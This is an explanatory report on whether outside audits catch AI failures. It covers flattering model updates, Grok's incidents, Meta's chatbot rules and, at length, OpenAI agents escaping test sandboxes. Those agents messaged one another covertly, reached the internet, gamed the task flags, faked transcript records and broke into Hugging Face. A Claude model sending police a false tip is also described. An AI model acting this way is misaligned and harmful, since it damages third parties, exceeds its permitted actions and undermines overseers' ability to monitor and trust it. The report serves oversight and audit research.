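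The other model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that the model sometimes went beyond its task even when testers had explicitly stated the limits, in a minority of cases by carrying out simulated software supply-chain attacks. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as critical and said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These restrictions follow from OpenAI's own rating, and no public evidence shows that AISI's finding caused them.

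### The four conditions applied to each case

The table leaves out GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay, because no public evidence connects those decisions to a finding by an outside assessor.

| Case and assessor | Did the assessment cover the fault? | Did it detect the fault? | Did it change what the developer did? | Would the fault have remained otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
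| Claude Opus 4, Apollo | Yes, in an early snapshot | Yes | Unclear, because Anthropic had its own reasons to retrain the model | Probably not |
| ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, UK AISI | Yes | Yes, seven universal attacks | Yes, before release | Plausibly, at least for some |
| ChatGPT agent's security, CAISI | Yes, after release | Yes, two flaws | Yes, within one business day | Probably, for some time |
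| gpt-oss, METR and others | Only the method of testing for danger | Yes, weaknesses in the method | Yes, the tests but apparently not the release decision | Plausibly, for some weaknesses |
| Recall, unnamed vendor | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not for the main faults, which critics had already found |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, UK AISI | Yes | Yes, one universal jailbreak | Yes, according to OpenAI | Plausibly |
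| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI | Yes | Yes, actions beyond the task | No public sign | No repair reported |

AISI's work on ChatGPT agent is the strongest example of an outside assessment improving a product before release. CAISI's work meets the last condition more clearly, because OpenAI had already released the product with the flaws in it, but that also means it was not a check before release. Both assessors looked at severe misuse or security, and neither examined how OpenAI decided to launch the agent. None of the seven cases involved a fault like the one in Gemini's pictures, where a product behaved embarrassingly for ordinary users.

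### Why averted failures are hard to count

Millions of people could see the faults in Gemini's image generator once Google released it, but it is harder to tell whether an audit has prevented a failure. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind the seven attacks that AISI reported, and no harm followed, though that might also have been true without the fixes. OpenAI thought that someone would have to probe the model for weeks or months to cause serious biological harm, and that it would often ban such a person first.

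Nobody knows how likely each of the seven attacks was to lead to a public disaster if it had gone unreported. If the chance was 2 per cent for each, an invented figure, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would have been 13 per cent (1 − 0.98⁷). That is well worth removing when the disaster is a biological attack. But there would still have been an 87 per cent chance that the public would see the same uneventful launch with or without AISI.

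A change to the model after an audit is equally weak proof that the audit prevented a failure. Anthropic changed Opus 4 substantially between the snapshot Apollo tested and the release, and that snapshot might well have caused a scandal if customers had received it. But Anthropic tests many snapshots during training and expects the early ones to have faults. Apollo's work averted a failure only if Anthropic would otherwise have released something close to that snapshot, and Anthropic's own findings make that unlikely.

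Developers also control most of the evidence. Anthropic chose to print Apollo's warning, and Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to publish the later comparison. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on gpt-oss. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, though METR's conclusions did not change. OpenAI also withheld the details of some attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason, but without the details readers can't judge how serious the faults were.

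This control could bias the record in either direction. A company has much more reason to publicise a flaw that it fixed in one business day than a warning that it ignored. Companies may even gain from announcing a delay, especially when politicians are watching. OpenAI announced its delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But companies publish system cards when they release models, so if an assessor persuaded a company to abandon a model, there would probably be no card, and the assessment could go unrecorded.

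Developers could make the fourth condition easier to check by depositing a dated list of known faults with a third party before an assessor starts work. Suppose a company's staff had listed 20 faults, and an outside team then found ten, eight of which were already on the list. The outsiders would have added two faults, and their results would also give a rough estimate of how many both teams had missed. Since the staff had found 80 per cent of the faults the outsiders found, they might have found about 80 per cent of all faults, which implies a total of 25 (20 ÷ 0.8). Together the two teams would have found 22, leaving about three. This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every fault was equally easy to find. In practice some faults are much harder to find, so the number left would probably be higher.

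## Which well-known failures got through, and would an audit have caught them?

The government testers who attacked ChatGPT agent checked whether it would help with biological weapons and looked for ways to hijack a computer. Several of the best-known AI failures of 2025 and early 2026 involved neither risk. ChatGPT flattered its users, Grok praised Hitler and later undressed people in photographs, and Meta's internal rules let chatbots flirt with children. Two outside firms had audited X, the social network where people made the Grok images, before the images spread. The first found X's handling of risks inadequate, and the second gave no opinion on it.

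### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger.

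The update combined several changes, one of which used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An auditor who examined the changes one at a time might well have approved them too, so she would have needed to test the combined model to find the problem.

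OpenAI's automated tests of that model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report flattery. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

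OpenAI's account mentions no outside review of the update. The company used outside red-teamers for its most capable models and for risky new products. It did not announce this update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle.

An auditor could have found the gap in the tests without using the model. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that they include an entire section against sycophancy. The auditor could have listed the rules, asked which test covered each one, and then written the missing test. For example, she might have given the old and new versions of the model fifty mediocre business plans, presenting each plan once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compared the praise.

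Spotting the missing test looks easier now than it would have in April, because other rules may also have lacked a test and the auditor would not have known which gap was about to matter. The testers' unease is also a weaker warning than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers feel uneasy about four updates in ten, and that one in ten is bad and always makes them uneasy. Then only a quarter of their warnings point to a bad update (0.1 ÷ 0.4), and a company that stopped for every warning would hold up three good updates for each bad one. OpenAI's staff faced that kind of choice. Pausing for a few days to find out what is bothering the testers may still be worthwhile.

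A process audit would therefore have covered the fault, which OpenAI had not fixed before the release, and quite probably detected it. It is less certain that OpenAI would have acted on the report, because it did not yet treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But it seems to have lacked evidence more than willingness to act, and a measured rise in flattery is harder to dismiss than an impression.

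The audit would have spared users a few days of the faulty version. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to sometimes invite volunteers to try early versions. Its list of improvements did not include an outside audit.

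### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread online hate, according to The New Arab.

xAI blamed a code change that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that the change unexpectedly brought back a set of old, deprecated instructions. One of them told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human". The faulty version ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. Musk gave a different explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both could be true, if the old instructions made Grok easier to provoke.

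xAI deleted posts, apologised, removed the old code and said it had restructured the system. Its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems quickly. In effect, the public was doing the testing.

No public evidence shows whether anyone outside xAI reviewed the change, or what checks its own staff made. In May, xAI had already said that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions caused the chatbot's unprompted replies about "white genocide". It had promised then to stop employees changing the instructions without permission and to monitor Grok constantly.

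An auditor who visited in June could have checked whether xAI had kept those promises. But she might have found a good rule about who could edit Grok's instructions and still missed the July fault, which came in through other code. To find the weakness, she would have had to ask what happens when an engineer changes something that isn't supposed to affect those instructions. A simple safeguard is a program that compares the full text the model receives before and after every code change, and holds the change until a named person approves any difference.

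Testing the model in June could not have revealed the fault, because the faulty version did not exist until 7 July. Reading the old instructions might not have helped much either, since a request to reply like a human sounds harmless and few people would have predicted that it would lead the model to praise Hitler.

An audit could therefore have prevented this failure only if it covered how updates go live. An auditor who examined that process could have noticed a missing check without predicting what would get through. After its embarrassment in May, xAI had little reason to refuse such an easy fix, and it evidently had not made an adequate one on its own.

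### Grok's images of real people

Around the end of 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress others in photographs. The campaign group AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. Around half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites another campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

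The Grok account admitted to "lapses in safeguards", according to GB News' *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom*. The company first limited image generation to subscribers, then announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing (PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*). By 13 and 14 January, the share of images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 per cent, but Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures. The speed of the fall on X suggests the company could have added at least some of these safeguards before the scandal.

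It is less clear what had changed to allow the images. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. No regulator had confirmed her view of the motives by early December 2026.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. They must also pay for an annual outside audit. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed Grok's features before deploying them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X did recognise generative AI in general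 as a significant source of risk, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026).

Two firms had audited X under this law before the images spread. The first was FTI Consulting, a business consultancy. In *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI judged X's assessment of systemic risks "not rigorous enough" and its measures against those risks ineffective. FTI also found that X's compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority, and saw little evidence that top management took part in decisions about risk.

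*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk. X argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating X, might disagree with FTI. X then hired the accounting firm BDO for the next audit.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covered 75 legal requirements. BDO reached a favourable conclusion on 51 of them, some with comments. It gave no conclusion on ten that the Commission was investigating, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. For the other 14, it could check only the design of X's processes, because nothing had triggered them during the period. BDO completed the report on 1 September 2025, less than four months before the images spread.

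The audit failed the first condition because BDO withheld judgement on the duties most relevant to the images. An auditor who did examine those duties could have listed every feature on X that creates pictures, looked for each in the risk report and found Grok missing. She could also have quickly tested Grok with photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. She could not have tested directly for sexual images of children, because creating them is a crime in Britain even with AI, but she could have asked to see the filters that were supposed to stop them.

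Hindsight makes this failure look more predictable than it was, though less so than with GPT-4o. Half of the sampled images were revealing, partly because a craze had spread, and staff trying out the feature would have asked for other things. But programs that undress people in photographs already had a bad reputation, and X itself had identified AI images as a risk.

X's record gives more reason to doubt that it would have acted. It had rejected FTI's criticisms sixteen months before the scandal, and nothing suggests that it would have taken a confidential warning about Grok more seriously. It did respond to the British regulator Ofcom, which found a separate problem while investigating X over Grok. Accounts that had not passed age checks could still access some age-restricted pornography. X fixed this immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).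 Unlike FTI, which could only write a negative report, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

Ofcom had announced no finding on the Grok images by its October update. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content.

The same difficulty has arisen outside AI. FTI also audited Pornhub and failed it on protecting minors two years in a row. The site still refuses to introduce site-wide age verification, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub argues that the checks would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but its audit did not change Pornhub's decision.

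### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors which chatbot replies to accept when building and training Meta's products. Global News carried the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

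According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules also limited such conversations, for example by banning descriptions of children under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone had therefore considered what to allow, so a typing error is unlikely. Individual approvers may still have read only the parts that concerned them.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta later blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm, according to The Decoder.

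There is no public evidence that anyone outside Meta had reviewed the rules. An auditor could have found the passage by reading the document, at a fraction of the cost of testing the model. If Stone is right that Meta's other policies prohibited such conversations, the auditor could also have found that the two sets of rules contradicted each other.

But an audit that only checked whether the chatbots followed the standards would have accepted flirtatious replies to children, because the standards allowed them. Only an auditor with permission to judge the standards themselves could have objected.

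The auditor would then have had to persuade people who had already approved the guidelines. Reuters notes that the Wall Street Journal had previously reported sexual role-play between Meta's chatbots and teenagers, but Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that Meta did not revise the guidelines until Reuters made them public. Meta acted when Reuters was about to publish the exact wording. A confidential audit report would have put less pressure on the company, unless it had gone to directors who had never seen the guidelines and were as shocked as the public was.

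### Which kind of audit would have been needed

The four failures differ in where an auditor could have seen the fault and in how much the company already knew.

| Case | Visible in documents? | Visible in tests? | Known inside the company? | Introduced by a later update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, a published rule had no test | Yes, if someone tested for flattery | Only as a vague unease | Yes, a new round of training |
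| Grok's antisemitic posts | Perhaps, as a missing check on code changes | Only once the change existed | No public evidence | Yes, a code change |
| Grok's images | Yes, the risk reports left out Grok | Yes, easily | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Yes, in plain words | Yes, but Meta's rules allowed the replies | Yes, senior staff had approved them | No |

Faults visible in documents are the easiest to find, and three of the four cases had one. Outside testers who receive only a model would not see them. An auditor with the documents could still miss them if she checked only that the paperwork existed. Albert reports that the first DSA auditors mostly did this, confirming that platforms had a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a remedy, but rarely asking whether the assessment was any good.

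Tests are better for finding faults that nobody intended and no document reveals. The changes to GPT-4o each looked fine on their own, and how they interacted became visible only once they were combined. A few requests for historical scenes would also have been enough to reveal the fault in Gemini's images.

An audit report does little to fix a fault that the company has knowingly accepted, unless the report reaches someone who can overrule the managers or the public will see it.

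### What counts as a major release when a product changes every week

An audit before each major release would have missed two of these failures if "major" meant a new model with a new name. OpenAI considered its April update fairly subtle, and xAI changed only code that fed into Grok. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Small changes can have large effects, but nobody can arrange a full audit every week.

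The law has not settled when a new feature needs a risk assessment either. The DSA's test is whether the feature is likely to have a critical impact on a platform's risks. Ofcom is applying a similar test to X by asking whether it updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Albert found that auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search had advised clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs an assessment. None of the three said that a particular feature should have had one. That would have meant deciding what "critical" means, and without such a decision the platforms were left to set much of the standard themselves.

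A workable definition would depend on what a change does and not on what the company calls it. A change could count as major if it does any of the following:

- gives users a new ability, such as editing photographs of real people;
- adds or reweights a reward signal in training;
- rewrites the standing instructions for a large share of users;
- opens the product to a new group, such as children.

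By this definition, GPT-4o's update would have needed an outside review because of the thumbs-up signal, however subtle OpenAI expected it to be, and so would Grok's image editing. xAI's code change would not have been reviewed, because nobody at xAI expected it to alter the instructions. Only an automatic check on every change can catch that kind of mistake.

For smaller changes, an auditor can examine how the company approves them. She could check that the automatic tests run every time, that a failed test stops an update, and that someone can restore the old version at night. She could also inspect a sample of past changes, but this is a poor way to find one bad update. If a company makes 52 changes a year and she picks ten at random, she has a 19 per cent chance (10 ÷ 52) of picking the bad one, which would already have reached the public.

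Gradual release helps with some faults. If xAI had first applied its July change to 1% of replies, far fewer people would have seen the posts before someone noticed the problem. Gradual release would have helped less with GPT-4o, because the first users liked being flattered.

Companies can also put off questions about pre-release testing by calling a release experimental. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, until 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. For three weeks, people could use the model but could not find out which risks Google had checked, how the model had done, or whether anyone outside the company had taken part. The delay does not show that Google skipped any tests, and no scandal followed. A requirement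 for an audit before release would need to apply from the first day the public can use a product, even if the developer calls it an experiment.

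## Can an audit before release catch failures that happen inside the company?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being asked to. OpenAI was testing the models internally and never intended to release the one behind most of the attack, so an audit before release would not have covered that model.

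### How a test became a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent (a model that uses tools and works on its own) must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access and meant each to work without the others. But they could all fetch software from one shared internal service, and they learned to use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

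In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI gave the main dates, including those on which its staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents during a training run | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this date, one team noticed messages and forbidden internet use |
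| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Traced a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Got back online and set up a new message board | Resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
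| 10–13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face login credentials and broke into the company's systems | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face, then disclosed it publicly |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The unreleased model powered about 95 per cent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000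 recorded events.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated grader would check how they had done it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI gave more weight to another motive, the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents got the flags, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

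### Why OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack

OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It also ran the models without the system instructions that customers' versions receive or the second model that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. In this respect, the version OpenAI used internally was much more dangerous than the version it would have sold.

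OpenAI also had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors.

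An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, found the message board and let the test continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the service's failure did not know about the message board. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that early signs should have led to a faster response, and said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled them.

### What the outside investigators could see

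OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

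OpenAI had planned only a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a much more complete set, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly". If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less accurate account. An auditor who gets a few days before a launch, with records the developer has chosen, runs the same risk.

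Three people could not read all those transcripts, many of which were millions of words long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although it had taken part in the attack. The model left a lot of data out of one draft chart and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also faked parts of the record in at least 96 transcripts, making it look as if they had run different commands. METR found only small trials of this technique, but better fakes would have been harder to spot.

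OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers too. The agreement excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

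In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer such access.

The limits on the investigation excluded the information most useful for process audits. The investigators could explain why an agent joined the attack, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why the team that saw the messages in May did not alert more people. The public has only OpenAI's account on both questions.

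### Which audit could have found the weakness, and when?

An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol as a product would probably have missed the problem, because the auditor would have examined the version with its safeguards on. To catch it, the auditor would have needed the wider scope that Brundage and colleagues propose, which includes models that only staff use.

With that scope, an auditor visiting in April could have asked for a list of every setting in which a model could run code, with the monitors that watched each one. The list would have shown no monitors for the cyber tests. This is the same kind of fault as the homework chatbot's unread inbox, and an auditor could find it without hacking skills. She could also have asked whether the sandboxes shared any service that could reach the internet.

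In June, she could have asked staff what strange behaviour they had seen recently and whom they had told. But only about 46 days passed between the sighting in late May and the attack on 11 July, so an annual audit on a random date would have had a 13 per cent chance of falling in that period (46 ÷ 365).

The best time for a review was 6 July, the day before the cyber tests resumed, when staff had just learned that agents had taken control of an internal service. A reviewer who asked for every earlier alert about that service would have found the one from 27 June, along with the message board. Companies don't schedule annual audits around such events, but they could require someone outside the team to approve restarting any test in which a model has broken through its restrictions.

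Any of these audits might have missed the software flaws that the agents used. The software's developers did not know about the flaws, and the agents found new ones after OpenAI blocked the first.

A company-wide audit in April would therefore have included the monitoring gap in its scope and probably detected it. OpenAI had not closed the gap by July, so the fourth condition for prevention is also met. The condition that OpenAI would have acted on the finding is doubtful. In April, its staff still had reason to trust the sandboxes, and extending the monitors would have used computing power. Even in late June, with much stronger evidence, the on-call staff did not think they needed to stop the test. A reviewer on 6 July would have had a better chance of getting OpenAI to act, if she could withhold approval for the restart.

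An auditor might also have questioned the test itself. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Removing every task that no model had solved would have greatly reduced the agents' incentive to cheat, but it would also have removed the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability. An alternative that kept those tasks would have been to let agents report that a task was impossible and reward them when they were right. OpenAI is now expanding training of this kind.

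### Auditing beforehand and investigating afterwards

An investigator starts with a known failure and works back to its causes. METR's team knew who the victim was, roughly when the attack had happened and where the agents had left their messages, and still needed three visits. An auditor in April would have had none of these clues and would have seen the gap in monitoring among many others, most of which never led to a disaster.

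According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth. Such investigations would give later auditors something specific to check.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tests and training runs where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An auditor could check whether the monitors were running in twenty recent tests chosen at random, and could trigger a fake alert at night to time the response. An audit in April could not have checked these promises because OpenAI had not yet made them.

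### Anthropic's false murder tip

Anthropic has also had failures in internal tests, though on a much smaller scale. It disclosed four earlier incidents in which models had internet access after being told they did not, and some attacked real systems. An outside partner had built all the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Outside organizations can therefore introduce faults as well as find them, as AISI's own tests of Mythos 5 also showed.

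Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new program that blocks attempts to escape from a test. The company also searched transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models for escapes and badly configured sandboxes.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that on 28 September Anthropic found a different kind of failure in its logs. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip, posing as a possible witness.

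Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police did not investigate the tip, which went to spam, but they called the delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach paid data. It switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

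The search that Anthropic described in August would probably have missed the tip, because it covered unreleased models and looked for sandbox faults, while Haiku was a released model using web access that Anthropic had given it. An audit before launch would not have helped either, unless it also covered later tests. But a reviewer of the plan for this test could have asked why a model practising on strangers' websites needed to submit anything.

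### Does public release still matter as a checkpoint?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned about harm inside AI companies eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack. METR argued that testing before release suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm other people while the company is still keeping it private. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue aims of its own during training or internal use. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before anyone turns the research into a product.

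METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also asked for better security and internal monitoring, more openness about how companies manage these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary, but not sufficient.

Apollo's Stix, Pistillo and colleagues likewise expected companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author and Apollo's chief executive, went further after the Hugging Face attack, writing in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." By October, Apollo was calling for AI companies to embed evaluators and give them lasting, deep access.

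The attack supports Hobbhahn's view of where harm can begin, since the agents' misbehaviour appeared in training in May and reached another company during a test in July. It also complicates his proposal that outsiders test models during training, because the July test gave the agents a reason to attack and had fewer safeguards. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier tests and tighter sandboxes help, but that it is still hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container.

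Hobbhahn's claim is too strong for ordinary product failures. Gemini's pictures, ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's images did most of their harm through public use. Most criminals also can't use a model before its release unless they steal it. Release is also a practical time for an audit because outsiders can see the date, whereas internal use may begin gradually and in secret. And because the company wants to release the product, an auditor whose approval it needs has some power over it.

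However, a long audit at release can widen the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap leaves society less able to understand and respond to AI, and concentrates power in fewer hands. If a company keeps using a model internally during a three-month audit, the audit also prolongs the period before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.

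It would be better to do most of the slow work before a model gets powerful tools or wide internal use. The audit at release could then focus on what changes when the public gets access, such as safeguards, system instructions and the kinds of people using the product. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but those auditors could help with failures like OpenAI's only if their contracts also cover models that the companies never plan to sell.

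## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the developer be trusted?

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report could mean losing the next contract. Toscano raised this concern when he said that a company should not be able to pay another firm for a better rating. Shopping around can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four honest firms each have an independent 30 per cent chance of approving a faulty product, because they check different things. A company that hires all four and uses the most favourable opinion has a 76 per cent chance of getting an approval (1 − 0.7⁴).

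The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed both and measured the results.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required some of its most polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual arrangement, the factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator.

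The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify it for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

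The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of them under a new arrangement, which lasted two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
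- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat visits made lying risky. If the colleges chose readings independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

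Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old arrangement. For dust from boilers, the ordinary auditors had reported only 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the ordinary auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

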